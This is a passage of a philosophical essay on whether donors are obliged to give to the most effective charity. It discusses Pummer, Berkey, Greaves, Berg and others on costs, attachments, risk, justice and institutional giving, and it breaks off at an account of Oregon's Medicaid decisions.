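Pummer doubts that people have such a freedom, and argues that even if they do, it is too weak to help. If it were strong, it would sometimes permit people to refuse to save a life even when saving it would require no sacrifice, which almost nobody accepts.

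A defender of Asymmetry could reply that people earn some freedom by making a sacrifice, so we can't measure that freedom in cases where helping requires no sacrifice. This has some appeal, since if a woman volunteers to give a kidney to a stranger, it would be presumptuous to insist that she give it to whichever patient would benefit slightly more. But her sacrifice isn't needed to explain why she may choose. Pummer himself thinks that a rescuer may save a bored person instead of a joyful one, even if saving the joyful person would lead to a much better outcome, because both have a serious interest in living. The idea that sacrifice earns freedom has to make a difference in harder cases, such as a choice between saving one life or a hundred. There it implies that a bystander who gives up her arm may let ninety-nine more people die than she needs to, which few people will believe.

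Another proposal is that people may use their bodies as they like because they own them, even when the alternatives require the same sacrifice. Pummer answers that in the two-button case the rescuer uses her body in the same way whichever button she presses. If she loses her legs either way, self-ownership gives her no reason to prefer the button that saves fewer. He adds that if both rescues required no sacrifice but used something she owned, it would still be wrong to save fewer people, so ownership seems too weak to justify that choice.

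Pummer accepts that autonomy can provide permitting reasons. In his 2025 article on compensated altruism, he discusses a person who may permissibly choose a career in music over one in medicine, even though medicine would be better for others and for her. On the view he sketches, autonomy gives people some freedom to choose between options that are valuable in different ways.

An appeal to autonomy would do little to justify giving to the less effective of two charities that hand out the same malaria nets in different districts, since both gifts are valuable in much the same way. It could do more to justify choosing a museum over a malaria charity, since they do different kinds of good. But the permission would also have to be strong enough to outweigh the lives the donor could save. That is more plausible for a choice of career, which shapes most of a person's life, than for a single donation.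 The donor would also have to explain why autonomy permits her to give to the museum but not to let a stranger die beside her for the sake of a painting, even if the sacrifice were the same.

When there is little or no requiring reason to make the better gift, as Sinclair thinks is normal with pure benefits, any of these freedoms could justify making a lesser one, but the donor hardly needs them. Pummer makes a similar point about forgiveness and small kindnesses. It is hard to see how forgiving two people could be wrong when one could forgive three just as easily, because it is far from clear that anything requires us to forgive.

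Promises are different. Suppose a man has made eleven promises to business associates, and keeping any of them has unexpectedly come to require so great a sacrifice that he may break them all. Pummer thinks it may well be wrong to make that sacrifice and keep only ten promises if the same sacrifice would let him keep all eleven. On this account, the man had a requiring reason to keep each promise from the start, and the sacrifice only excused him from acting on it. If he makes the sacrifice to keep ten, it no longer counts against keeping the eleventh, so he has no excuse for breaking it.

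### Praise for a wrong act

It may seem harsh to say that a person who gives up her legs did wrong, but Pummer argues that she may also deserve praise, and more than somebody who permissibly did nothing. This requires rejecting the common view that a wrong act always deserves blame on balance unless the person has an excuse.

He gives two principles. A person deserves some praise for an act if there is a requiring reason to do it and a permitting reason not to, and she deserves more as either reason gets stronger. She deserves some blame if she falls short of the act she has most requiring reason to do and lacks an adequate justification. The blame grows as the shortfall gets larger or her justification gets weaker. Both principles can apply to one act, so we have to weigh the praise against the blame.

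Suppose a man misses an expensive flight to save one stranger, but lets another die because saving both would also have muddied his clothes. He deserves some credit for missing the flight, but more blame for letting the other stranger die. Suppose instead that a woman sacrifices her hand to save a hundred lives, but won't also stub her toe to save another stranger's finger. Pummer thinks she acts wrongly but still deserves praise overall.

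But neither of them was allowed to do nothing. To find an act that is wrong but more praiseworthy than a permissible alternative, we need a case where the sacrifice is large enough to be optional. The table gives his verdicts on four such cases.

| What the rescuer does | What she could have done at the same cost | Verdict on what she does |
|---|---|---|
| Loses her legs to save one stranger | Save the same stranger and another | Wrong, and probably not praiseworthy overall |
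| Dies to save ten strangers | Save the same ten and another stranger's finger | Wrong, but praiseworthy overall |
| Loses her legs to save one stranger | Save two other strangers | Wrong, but can be praiseworthy overall |
| Dies to save ten strangers and X | Save the same ten, with Y and Z instead of X | Wrong, but praiseworthy overall |

The first and third rows involve the same sacrifice and the same number of lives, but the first is a no-conflict case and the third is a conflict case. Pummer thinks that a conflict reduces the blame in two ways. The shortfall is smaller, because saving the lone stranger meets a need that would otherwise go unmet. The rescuer can also have a better motive in a conflict case. In the no-conflict case, her best possible motive is a wish to help somebody, regardless of how many, which he calls "innumerate altruism". He compares it to sayings in the Talmud and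 the Qur'an that equate saving one life with saving the whole world. In the conflict case, she may care about everyone involved, and care more about two people than about one, but fail to give the numbers their proper weight.

According to *Impermissible Altruism*, a reply to Pummer, these rescuers' motives make no sense. A woman who is prepared to die for ten people has no reason to let an eleventh lose a finger, and if we can't understand why she did it, we can't judge her. Real donors are easier to understand, because someone who gives to a symphony orchestra is supporting something she values. A hateful motive would explain the rescuer's choice but also undermine any praise for her. An acceptable motive, such as loyalty to a friend, might make the choice permissible.

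This objection is strongest in no-conflict cases. In conflict cases, we can easily imagine a rescuer who sees one person's face first and acts before thinking about the other two. Donors often choose charities in much the same way, without any special attachment that would make choosing differently a sacrifice.

Another objection in the reply is that the rescuer does two things, only one of which is wrong. Suppose that before she dies she has to sign a consent form and put it in either a red urn or a green one. If she uses the green urn, the eleventh stranger keeps his finger, but she uses the red one. It is natural to say that she did something admirable by agreeing to die and something else wrong by choosing the red urn. According to *Impermissible Altruism*, pressing a single button merely combines the two acts.

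Pummer leaves open whether the wrong act is a composite of this kind. He thinks that one wrong part makes the whole wrong, while praise for one part can outweigh blame for another. So the objection may change how we count acts without changing what we should think of the rescuer. It is also a problem for McMahan, because in the urns case the rescuer decides to die before she chooses whom to help, much as in Kagan's building. If the urns and buttons cases deserve the same verdict, the order of the two decisions can't matter much.

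Suppose a man can save two strangers only by releasing a gas that will paralyse him and an innocent third person. Pummer thinks the man doesn't deserve praise overall for doing it, however much he suffers. To explain this, he suggests that a wrong act is praiseworthy overall only if it is far enough above the worst option compared with how far it falls below the best. Releasing the gas is the worst option, so it doesn't meet this condition. The rescuer who dies for ten people does meet it, since her act is vastly better than doing nothing and falls short of the best option by only a finger.

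Pummer applies this to donors who could have saved at least twice as many people by giving the same sum to another charity. On his view, they may act wrongly and still deserve more praise than people who permissibly keep their money. That is plausible when the better charity saves two lives for every one the worse charity saves. It is less plausible when the better charity saves a hundred, because the donor then saves only one more life than someone who gives nothing, and ninety-nine fewer than they could have. Pummer doesn't say how large the shortfall can be before the donor stops deserving more praise. But as the difference between charities grows, it becomes easier to show that giving to the worse one is wrong and harder to show that the donor deserves praise for it.

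Her motives and knowledge matter as well. Barry and Lazar describe a rescuer who gets flustered and saves only one of a man's legs when he could have saved both. He has done the wrong thing and should apologise, but he hasn't shown the man disrespect, and what he did was better than nothing. Many donors are in a similar position because they don't know that a better charity exists.

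## How demanding the obligation is once costs and attachments count

Defenders of the conditional obligation hoped to avoid demanding heavy sacrifices. Their examples involve donors who care equally about two charities, but real donors usually have favourites. If giving up a favourite is a sacrifice, and sacrifices can excuse people from doing the most good, the obligation may apply to hardly anyone.

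### The woman who prefers dogs

McMahan raised the problem using the example of a philanthropist who is fonder of dogs than of people. She is morally permitted to keep her wealth, because giving it away would be a great sacrifice. Giving it to people would be a slightly greater sacrifice than giving it to dogs, since she would also lose the satisfaction of helping dogs. In a passage that Pummer quotes, McMahan infers that this extra sacrifice seems to exempt her from any duty to help people instead.

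The weak principle applies only when the better act requires no greater sacrifice, so it wouldn't cover her if she preferred dogs even slightly, as Pummer admits. He also counts frustrated desires as costs. Donors presumably want whatever they voluntarily choose more than the alternatives, so the principle might never apply to anybody. He suggests two solutions. We could use "desire" in a narrower sense, so that people can choose something without desiring it more. Or we could accept that every alternative has some cost but deny that costs of this kind excuse very much, which would require a stronger principle than the weak one.

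McMahan's inference also has a gap. The dog lover gives up the money whichever charity she picks, so only her disappointment at not helping dogs could excuse her, and that may be small.

Pummer brings this out by changing Arm Donor. The bystander can lose her arm to save the one, or lose her arm and suffer a mild sore throat to save the hundred. It still seems wrong to save the one, although saving the hundred now costs more. He therefore offers three stronger versions of Avoid Gratuitous Worseness, which differ in how much extra the better act may cost:

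- "Still pretty weak": the better act may cost slightly more.
- "Moderate": it may cost moderately more.
- "Strong": it may cost much more.

Pummer finds the "still pretty weak" version plausible as it stands, but thinks the principle becomes less plausible as it gets stronger. He might not require any further cost from people who are very badly off or have already sacrificed a great deal for others, but few affluent people are in either group. So if giving elsewhere would only slightly disappoint the dog lover, she acts wrongly by giving to the dogs. If dogs are the centre of her life, we would need a stronger version of the principle to criticise her.

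### Berkey's argument

Berkey argues that effective altruists can't stop there. In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. A conditional obligation to give to the more effective charity applies only when giving there would cost the donor no more.
2. Caring more about one cause makes it costlier to give to another.
3. Donors who give to less effective charities usually care more about the work those charities do.
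4. So the conditional obligation covers few of the gifts that effective altruists criticise.
5. To criticise the rest, they must hold that donors ought to bear some extra cost in order to do much more good.
6. If someone ought to bear a cost of a certain size to do a certain amount of extra good, she ought to bear it whether or not she is already giving.
7. So effective altruists must accept that well-off people have at least fairly demanding *unconditional* obligations to give.

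Line 6 is hard to resist because if a bystander who is losing an arm must also put up with a sore throat to save ninety-nine more people, then surely a bystander who is losing nothing must put up with one to save ninety-nine people. The "still pretty weak" principle also implies that doing nothing is wrong here, since it is much worse than saving them, and saving them requires only a slightly greater sacrifice. Pummer accepts this because it matches the verdict that we must muddy our shoes to save a drowning child. But any change that makes the principle cover more donors also increases what people who give nothing have to give.

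Line 3 is an easily overstated claim about donors' motives. Greaves points out in *Being right on the money* that a donor who has lost a relative to cancer still wants her money to do as much as possible for cancer patients. She would feel like a fool if she learned that £100 to one cancer charity did more for them than her £1,000 to another.

The conditional obligation therefore covers many choices within a cause but constrains choices between causes much less, including the comparisons effective altruists are best known for. Greaves says that no cancer charity comes near the Against Malaria Foundation in estimated cost-effectiveness, so a donor who is permitted to stay loyal to cancer charities is permitted to pass up most of the good she could do.

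A better reply concerns the step from line 6 to line 7. Saving lives by switching charities often requires less sacrifice than saving them by giving money, so a person who gives without being obliged to might still be obliged to switch.

Suppose a nurse earns $60,000 a year and is thinking of giving $6,000. A malaria charity would save two lives with it. A cancer charity would do as much good as saving one life, and she prefers it because her brother died of cancer. Turning away from it would be as bad for her as losing $1,000. Switching to the malaria charity would therefore cost her $1,000 for one extra life, whereas giving to the malaria charity instead of keeping the money would cost her $3,000 for each life. What she must do depends on the most that morality requires her to lose to save one life:

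| Most she must lose to save one life | May she keep the $6,000? | If she gives it, may she choose the cancer charity? |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $1,000 to just under $3,000 | Yes | No |
| $3,000 or more | No | No |

In the middle row, the nurse has a conditional obligation but no unconditional one, although the same rule governs both choices. The row covers a wider range as the difference between the charities grows. If the cancer charity did only a hundredth as much good as the malaria charity, switching would cost her about $505 per life. The row disappears if her tie to the cancer charity is so strong that leaving it would be as bad as losing $3,000 or more.

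This is a gap in Berkey's argument, but it may not help much. To place a woman with a $60,000 income in the middle row, we have to believe that she may let a child die to avoid losing $3,000. Few people would say that if the child were drowning in front of her and the only cost were a ruined $3,000 watch. So for a first rescue she seems to belong in the bottom row, as Berkey would expect. The middle row is more believable for a nurse who has already paid for ten rescues.

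Another reply is to give some losses more weight than others. Pummer suspects that people must accept a moderate loss to their projects for a much better outcome, but he is less sure that they must accept a moderate loss of well-being. If the two kinds of loss do differ in this way, the nurse might have to give up her preference for the cancer charity, which is a project, but still be free to keep her $6,000, which protects her well-being.

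But people also spend money on projects. If projects carry little weight, it is unclear why the nurse may keep money she is saving for a sailing trip. Andreas Mogensen, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue that giving usually takes less from a donor's well-being than people assume. Effective altruists who agree with them can't easily use lost well-being to explain why giving is optional.

### Strict about where, lenient about how much

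Berkey's conclusion is awkward for effective altruism, which tends to be strict about where people give and lenient about how much. Greaves doubts that any sensible moral theory supports this combination. One natural explanation of why people needn't give away nearly everything is that they are allowed to put extra weight on their own projects, friends and family. But those attachments can also give them reason to choose a less effective charity.

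In one of Greaves's examples, a neighbour's child comes to the door asking for sponsorship for a swim in aid of Save the Children. It would seem churlish to refuse on the grounds that £5 would do more good elsewhere. In another, a traveller gets to know people in a refugee camp who badly need food and medicine, but saves her money for a more effective charity. If the traveller's own concerns allow her to keep part of her income, Greaves finds it hard to see how morality could forbid her to give some of that part to the refugees. Greaves is not defending gifts made on a whim, since a whim gives a donor no personal reason to prefer one charity.

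Greaves thinks the usual combination makes sense as marketing. Where people give tends to matter far more than how much they give, and switching charities is a smaller sacrifice for them than giving more. Raising a gift from 1 to 10 per cent of income multiplies its effect by about ten, while moving it to a charity that is 100 times as effective multiplies its effect by a hundred.

But these facts also matter morally if people's obligations depend on how much good they can do and at what cost. The nurse's case shows how one rule could often require people to switch but seldom to give more. The rule couldn't justify being strict about every gift, because the £5 for the swim would do very little good anywhere and refusing the child would be unpleasant.

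Berg starts from the same imbalance but would correct it in the other direction. One of several justifications she considers is that any point at which people have given enough is arbitrary, and MacAskill has conceded that 10 per cent is. Berg answers that many effective altruists are utilitarians, who do have a non-arbitrary point, much like the one in the strong version of Singer's principle. If effective altruism is only a project, she sees no reason why it should take 10 per cent of someone's income instead of 1 or 75.

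Another attempt appeals to alienation, on the grounds that people who had to give away half their income would lose touch with what matters to them. Berg points out that parents often spend much more than 10 per cent of their income on their children without feeling alienated. A parent whose child had cancer might feel more alienated by giving 10 per cent to control schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, than by giving 20 per cent to cancer research.

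Berg concludes that effective altruists should raise their standard for how much to give, because lowering their standard for where to give would leave them with no grounds for criticising gifts made out of bias or sentiment. This is a good argument against people already committed to doing the most good, but it has less force against someone who believes in moral options. She can follow Greaves and relax both standards, provided she accepts that some gifts to cancer charities are permissible.

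### A lifetime of opportunities

Neither argument settles how much the nurse should give, and she will never run out of people to help. If she must pay $3,000 to save one child, and then the same to save the next, twenty payments would use up her income for the year.

Pummer's solution in *The Rules of Rescue* is to let permitting reasons build up too. He counts the cost of the next rescue together with what a person has sacrificed, and will sacrifice, by helping others over her life. A nurse who has given away $100,000 could therefore refuse to make a payment that would have been required if it had been her first. Igneski's review describes his image of requiring reasons as a tide and permitting reasons as a breakwater that holds it back. Pummer also counts autonomy as a permitting reason, so a person's freedom to shape her own life can permit her not to help even when helping would cost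 her little.

On Pummer's view, a special connection to someone, unlike distance, can also make it permissible to save fewer people. So the nurse may save her friend from drowning even if the same money would save two strangers. Her tie to the cancer charity is weaker, because she has never met the patients it will help. It would be stronger if her brother were still alive and the charity were treating him.

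Pummer concludes that many people must spend at least 10 per cent of their time and money helping others over their lives, and must allocate this minimum cost-effectively. The figure is approximate, and he says that for many of us the requirement will be "considerably lower or higher". This obligation is unconditional, so someone who gives nothing violates it, and Pummer's conclusion is therefore close to Berkey's. The conditional obligation still matters above the minimum, where giving is optional.

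He also allows people to decline to be effective altruists if they provide at least as much help over their lives as they would have as effective altruists. Matching an effective altruist's spending isn't enough if the money does less good. For example, someone with a personal connection to a charity that is half as effective may give to it if she gives twice as much. Berg calls this "big altruism", a name from an early draft of Pummer's book. The donor's tie to the charity doesn't reduce the help she owes, but it lets her provide that help in a more expensive way.

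Berg sees this as a reasonable compromise in some cases and useless in others. If an arts charity does a tenth as much good per dollar as the best charities, a donor would have to give it her entire income to match the good done by giving them 10 per cent. Real arts charities probably do even less good per dollar. Berg also thinks that big altruism abandons something central to effective altruism, because a donor who gives $12,000 to a charity half as effective as the best could have done twice as much good with the money elsewhere. This is a fair objection to calling the donor an effective altruist, but it doesn't show that she acts wrongly, since switching the whole $12,000 would mean giving up the cause she cares about.

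The figure of 10 per cent is harder to defend. Igneski objects that *The Rules of Rescue* doesn't explain how strong a permitting reason must be to stop requiring reasons from creating an obligation, or why the two should balance at a moderate level. Someone could use the same framework to defend 2 per cent by giving personal costs more weight, or 40 per cent by giving them less. Pummer's account explains why there is a limit and what can change it, but the level of the limit depends on a judgment about how much is reasonable.

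### One donor's budget

The views differ widely on what the nurse should do with her $60,000 income. For simplicity, assume that she has nobody to support and has never given to charity.

| View | How much she must give this year | Where she may give it |
|---|---|---|
| Common view | Nothing | Either charity |
| Weak principle | Nothing | Either charity, since she would be sorry to leave the cancer charity |
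| "Still pretty weak" principle | Whatever would cost her only slightly | The malaria charity, if losing $1,000 is a slight cost to her; otherwise either |
| Greaves's permissive suggestion | Perhaps $6,000 | Mostly the malaria charity, with some for the cancer charity |
| Pummer's 10 per cent minimum | Enough to do as much good as $6,000 does at the malaria charity | The malaria charity, or the cancer charity if she gives $12,000 |
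| Berg's stricter effective altruism | Much more than $6,000 | The malaria charity |
| Act consequentialism | Nearly everything she can spare | The malaria charity |

Under Pummer's minimum, the nurse could also give $3,000 to the malaria charity and $6,000 to the cancer charity, a total of $9,000, or 15 per cent of her income. This option depends on the cancer charity being half as effective as the malaria charity, which is a generous assumption. If it were a hundredth as effective, she would have to give it $600,000, or ten years' income, to match $6,000 given to the malaria charity.

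She would probably do better to split a smaller sum, as Pummer noted in 2016. He thought costs might permit a donor to give part of her money, but not all of it, to a cause close to her heart. Suppose the nurse mainly wants to give something in her brother's memory. Sending her first $1,000 to malaria instead of cancer would then be as bad for her as losing $900, while sending the other $5,000 to malaria would be as bad as losing only $100.

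Moving the first $1,000 would save a sixth of a life on average, at a cost to her of $5,400 per life. Moving the other $5,000 would save five-sixths of a life, at a cost of $120 per life. She therefore has a much better excuse for giving $1,000 to the cancer charity than for giving it the whole $6,000. To help at least as much as an effective altruist who gave 10 per cent, she would have to give $1,000 to the cancer charity and $5,500 to the malaria charity, a total of $500 more than if she had no favourite.

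## Deontic constraints: harm, risk and justice

A donor may also have to pass over the most effective option because it would wrong somebody. Pummer set such cases aside in 2016. His principle applies only when other things are equal, and he assumed that every charity he discussed did good overall, harmed nobody and infringed no rights.

Without that restriction, the conditional obligation could require people to steal or deceive. Suppose the woman with $1,000 keeps her employer's accounts and could send $100,000 of the firm's money to the more effective charity without getting caught. A fundraiser might double the donations he raises by inventing a dying child. A graduate might be able to give away the most money by selling worthless pensions to old people. Each of these acts could do more good than any honest alternative.

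Singer counted doing something wrong in itself among the sacrifices that excuse people from helping. Pummer points out in *Risky Giving* that Singer's principle therefore doesn't oblige anyone to rob the rich for charity, even if the world would be better for it.

### Why a lower score is not enough

We could allow for constraints by counting theft as bad and subtracting its badness from the good that the stolen money does. Suppose $1,000 does ten units of good at the more effective charity and one unit at the other. The stolen $100,000 would do 1,000 units. If we subtract 500 for the theft, stealing still does far more good on balance than either donation. It also takes none of the woman's own money, so she can't object to the cost, and she would have an *unconditional* duty to steal. If we subtracted more, the same problem would arise once she had access to a large enough account.

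A constraint rules out the theft before we compare any options. That leaves the woman with the three options she started with, and the conditional obligation applies to those. The people whom the stolen money would have helped can't complain that she did less good than she could have, because she had no right to help them that way. When doing the most good requires a personal sacrifice instead, people are still free to do it. A bystander who gives up an arm she could have kept is a hero, but an embezzler isn't, however well he spends the money.

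Few people think constraints are absolute. Most would let a passer-by take a stranger's boat without asking if that was the only way to reach a drowning child. On this more moderate view, a constraint rules out an option unless the option does enough good to justify breaking the constraint. If it does, we compare it with the other options as usual.

### Charities that may do harm

Few donors have the chance to embezzle, but many give to charities that could hurt someone. Pummer quotes the philosopher Leif Wenar, who warned in 2010 that aid may strengthen warlords and corrupt officials, draw people away from work that supported them, raise inflation and delay political reform. A donor may therefore leave some people worse off than if she had done nothing, even if the project helps overall. The man at Singer's pond runs no such risk, since even if he walks on, the child is no worse off than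 if he had never come.

To explain when this matters, Pummer borrows Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's distinction between imposing a risk on someone for their own benefit and imposing it for the benefit of others. In his case Risks to the Ill, a hundred people each have a 20 per cent chance of surviving a terrible illness. Putting a drug in the water supply would raise each person's chance to 80 per cent, even allowing for a 10 per cent risk that the drug itself is fatal. In Risks to the Healthy, another drug would raise each ill person's chance from 20 to 90 per cent, but a hundred healthy people drink the same water, and each would have a 10 per cent risk of dying from the drug.

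On average, the drug in Risks to the Ill saves sixty people, while the drug in Risks to the Healthy saves seventy and kills ten, a net gain of sixty lives. The two cases are therefore equivalent if only the number of lives matters. Pummer thinks the drug is much harder to justify when healthy people drink it, because they face a risk with no benefit to themselves. In Risks to the Ill, everyone who faces the risk has better prospects with the drug than without it.

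Pummer doesn't treat either judgment as absolute. A ban on endangering one person for another's sake would forbid almost everything, since any act might harm someone. And one ill person's objection to the drug need not always prevail if the other ninety-nine want it. He holds that the larger the risk and the harm, the more good an act must be likely to do.

A more precise question is how many lives a gift must save, on average, for each person it kills. For example, a gamble with an even chance of saving 101 people and an even chance of killing 100 others saves 50.5 people and kills 50 on average. If all the lives count equally, act consequentialism would require anyone who could take this gamble without any sacrifice to take it. But the gamble saves only slightly more than one person for each person it kills, and hardly anyone who believes in a constraint against killing would allow that.

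In a harder case, a donor can give the same sum to either of two charities. The risky one has a 90 per cent chance of saving a hundred people and a 10 per cent chance of killing ten bystanders. The safe one will certainly save forty and endanger nobody. On average, the risky charity saves ninety people and kills one, so it does more than twice as much good. Without a deontic constraint, the donor would have to choose it if she gave at all.

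It seems that ninety rescues are available to justify each killing. But she could save forty people without endangering anyone, so what she gets by accepting the danger is only the other fifty. McMahan mentions a constraint of necessity that points the same way. It forbids a harmful method of rescue when a harmless one would work equally well and require no greater sacrifice. If we extend the idea to rescues of different sizes, a donor has to justify the danger by the *extra* good it makes possible. What she may do then depends on how strict the constraint is:

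| Lives that must be saved to justify each killing | If only the risky charity is available | If the safe charity is available too |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | She may give or keep her money | If she gives, she must choose the risky charity |
| More than 50, up to 90 | She may give or keep her money | If she gives, she must choose the safe charity |
| More than 90 | She must not give | If she gives, she must choose the safe charity |

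In the middle row, the less effective gift is the only one she may make, though the risky charity would have been acceptable if the safe one didn't exist. In the top row, the constraint makes no difference to her choice. No one knows exactly how strict the constraint is, and a donor who can't tell which row is right has a reasonable excuse for choosing the safe charity.

Real charities are usually less dangerous than this. Pummer judged that the Against Malaria Foundation and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which distributes deworming tablets, carried relatively little risk of serious harm. The known risks include people using bednets to catch fish, which could lead to overfishing. Where such risks fall only on people who receive the nets or tablets, the case is like Risks to the Ill. But Pummer grants that the dangers on Wenar's list could reach nearly everyone in the region, including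 people the charity doesn't treat. He replies that controlling these diseases probably helps the whole region's economy, so even people who receive no net stand to gain. This reply is the weaker part of his case, because an average gain across a region doesn't show that a fisherman whose catch is shrinking can expect to be better off.

Even so, the constraint is unlikely to excuse many donors. *Effective Altruism, Global Justice, and Individual Obligations* (Berkey 2023) cites GiveWell's estimate that its recommended charities save a life for roughly $3,500 to $5,500. A donor who spends $50,000 on a guide dog for fear that bednets might hurt someone fails to save about ten lives in order to avoid a small risk, and only a very strict constraint would require that. If she is still worried, she could fund research into which charities work, an option Pummer thinks carries virtually no risk of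 harm. She could also save the money until the risks are better understood, though she might then never give it.

### Money that may not be the donor's

A constraint against stealing protects other people's property from the donor. Some defenders of the common view think her own property rights also protect her choice of charity. Pummer answered in 2016 that owning $1,000 doesn't entitle her to save one stranger with it instead of a hundred. He also pointed out in a note that the richest people may have no moral right to some of the wealth they legally hold, depending on which theory of ownership is correct.

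On an egalitarian theory, what people are entitled to depends on how wealth is distributed, so someone with far more than a fair share has a weak claim to the excess, however honestly she earned it. On a libertarian theory, it depends on how they got their wealth, so she owns whatever she acquired justly or received from someone who owned it, even if other people are starving.

The libertarian theory makes the donor's ownership depend on how everyone before her got the money, and few large fortunes have a history free of injustice, which weakens what looks like her best defence. Berkey adds that libertarians have reasons of their own to think that very poor people are victims of injustice, such as past violations of their ancestors' rights and border controls that stop them from moving to richer countries. But these injustices don't prove that any particular nurse's salary is tainted, so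 a libertarian can accept them and still say that the nurse owns all of her salary.

If part of her money isn't morally hers, her option to keep that part is much weaker. She had the option because giving is a sacrifice, and losing something she had no right to is a poor excuse for not helping. A man who learns that he bought a stolen car can't justify keeping it by saying he would miss it. Pummer suggests that people arguably must use such property in whatever way does the most good, or at least that they have far fewer options about how to use it. McMahan takes this view of most of Leona Helmsley's billions. He thinks her wishes about that money were irrelevant, and that if she had tried to burn it, she would have had no right to stop others from interfering.

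Suppose that just institutions would have left the nurse with $55,000 of her $60,000 income. Then she has an unconditional duty to give up $5,000, and the conditional obligation applies only to gifts from the remaining $55,000. Giving $1,000 of her own to a cause she likes doesn't reduce the $5,000 she owes. But nobody can work out how much she owes with any confidence, since it depends on a theory of justice and a guess about what everyone would have earned in a just world.

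### Debts to particular people

McMahan's view that the money should do the most good assumes that it belongs to nobody. Pummer (2019), in a review of Paul Woodruff's edited collection *The Ethics of Giving*, points out that it may instead belong to the poor. A burglar who spends his victim's savings on bednets has still robbed her. Lechterman (2019), also reviewing the book, notes that people who aren't entitled to their resources have no right to give them away, whether to their favourite causes or to those effective altruists recommend.

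Woodruff accepts this consequence. Berkey reports in his review of *The Ethics of Giving* that Woodruff compares people who have profited from unjust institutions to people holding stolen goods. In Woodruff's view, they must make restitution to those who lost wealth as a result of their gains, even if the money would do more good elsewhere.

In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt argues that people who have done nothing wrong can still owe compensation. He imagines four farmers on an island, each of whom needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. One secretly diverts an underground river to enrich her own land, but the water reaches a neighbour's land instead, and she kills herself. The neighbour, who knew nothing about the plan, harvests 400 kilos. Another farmer harvests nothing and will starve. The last has 700 kilos, which she produced by working from dawn to dusk. Butt thinks it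 would be objectionable to make the hardest worker feed the starving farmer merely because she has the most, since the neighbour's surplus came from the starving farmer's loss.

Butt's example is about who should pay, but we can adapt it to ask who should be paid. Suppose two shipwrecked sailors wash ashore, each needing only 100 kilos of food to survive until a ship comes. The lucky neighbour can use her 200 spare kilos to save either both sailors or the farmer. Most people would save the sailors if nobody had a special claim to the food. But if it is owed to the farmer, giving it to the sailors is a little like taking it from the farmer's store. The debt is then a constraint on saving the sailors, though it probably wouldn't rule out saving two hundred of them.

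In *The Problem With Discretionary Philanthropy*, Cordelli (2016) gives debts of this kind a much larger role in charity. She argues that when governments cut schools and health care, rich people pay less tax and can buy what they need privately, while the poorest go without. She thinks rich citizens therefore owe reparations to the fellow citizens whom these cuts harm. Even those who gain nothing can be liable, in her view, because a democratic state acts in its citizens' name. She holds that donors should give as if repaying a debt, starting with urgent needs such as primary education and maternal care, and should not let personal attachments influence their choices.

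Cordelli's view gives donors less freedom to choose favourite causes than effective altruism does, but it directs their money to different recipients. A rich American who followed her advice would pay for schooling in a poor American district before buying bednets for children abroad, even if the nets did far more good. However, her argument for liability isn't obviously limited to domestic injustice. If citizens are answerable for unjust policies carried out in their name, they are presumably answerable for trade or foreign policies that harm people in other countries. Their combined debts at home and abroad may then be more than they can pay.

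Berkey tries to reconcile what donors owe with effectiveness. He argues that people who benefit from unjust global institutions have no right to choose what happens to the wealth they gain that way, and must use it where it will best remedy the disadvantages of those whom injustice has harmed. He starts from the requirement, common to nearly all theories of justice, that everyone should have enough to meet their basic needs. He thinks this requirement concerns outcomes, though it need not rest on consequentialism. Similarly, a promise to meet a friend at the airport is kept only if the promiser is there on time. So a gift that lets more people meet their basic needs makes the world less unjust, and one that does this for twice as many people does more to correct the injustice.

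Berkey argues against Woodruff that if justice entitles everyone in the world to a decent minimum, the same institutions have wronged all of the global poor. On this view, a donor has no reason to put some of them ahead of others. He also doubts Woodruff's claim that people who had a subsidised education at Princeton owe their fair share to education in particular. If the well-off mostly supported the kinds of institution that had helped them, they could entrench the injustice they were supposed to repair.

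These replies work best when a donor can't trace her gains to anyone in particular. In Butt's example she can, and the fact that other people are equally poor would not answer the starving farmer's claim. Berkey also infers rather quickly that someone who owes something to a large group may pay whichever members are cheapest to help. If a man owes $100 to each of ten people and has only $300, he could pay three of them in full or give everyone $30. Paying the three who need it most might do the most good, but the other seven could fairly say that he still owes them. A donor who owes something to all of the world's poor is in much the same position when she spends everything on bednets, because people who live where there is no malaria get nothing.

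## Whether the obligation differs between agents and fields of action

The donor in most of the examples is a private person with her own money. She is permitted to keep it because giving would be a sacrifice, and perhaps because she is free to run her own life. Many people who decide where help goes lack one or both of these reasons.

### Poor donors and very rich ones

A woman who lives on $15,000 a year and gives $50 to charity has a very strong case for keeping the money. Suppose she is choosing between two malaria charities and doesn't mind which gets it. Giving to the better one requires no extra sacrifice, so even Pummer's weak principle applies to her. But Pummer might not require very badly off people to make any extra sacrifice, however small. Spending an evening comparing charities and disappointing a neighbour who collects for the local hospice are both sacrifices, so the conditional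 obligation will seldom constrain her.

A man with $2 billion can give away $10 million and live exactly as before. The loss to his well-being is too close to zero to justify keeping the money, and he could repeat the gift many times before his lifetime losses began to add up. He therefore has an *unconditional* obligation to give, even if every dollar is rightfully his.

A billionaire may have projects he would hate to abandon, such as a museum he has planned for twenty years. But attachments don't grow in proportion to wealth. He is unlikely to love his museum a thousand times as much as a man with $2 million loves his. His attachment might excuse spending some of his fortune on the museum, but not giving the rest to mediocre charities.

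### Spending other people's money

An officer at a charitable foundation gives up nothing when she signs a grant for $1 million, and she may not keep the money herself. She is like the woman who had already put $1,000 into an account that can pay out only to charities. Her duty to choose well is unconditional, and her private loyalties don't weaken it. If her brother died of cancer, she might give some of her own salary to a cancer charity, but his death would be no reason to send the foundation's money there.

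The founder's instructions can limit the officer's choice. If the founder left the money to fight blindness, the officer may have to pass over malaria nets and look for the best charity that fights blindness. The founder had a choice when she wrote those instructions, so the conditional obligation applied to her then.

A company manager is in a similar position if the owners have agreed to a charity budget. If they haven't, a manager who gives away the profits looks more like an embezzler. Corporate gifts can also be advertising. A supermarket may sponsor the town's football club because its customers like the club, and switching to a malaria charity could then cost the owners sales. That loss may excuse not switching, but only for the part of the budget that buys goodwill.

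### Why a health service must spend well

In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died after Oregon's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. Despite public outrage, Oregon's legislators decided to extend health care to more people rather than pay for expensive procedures for a few.

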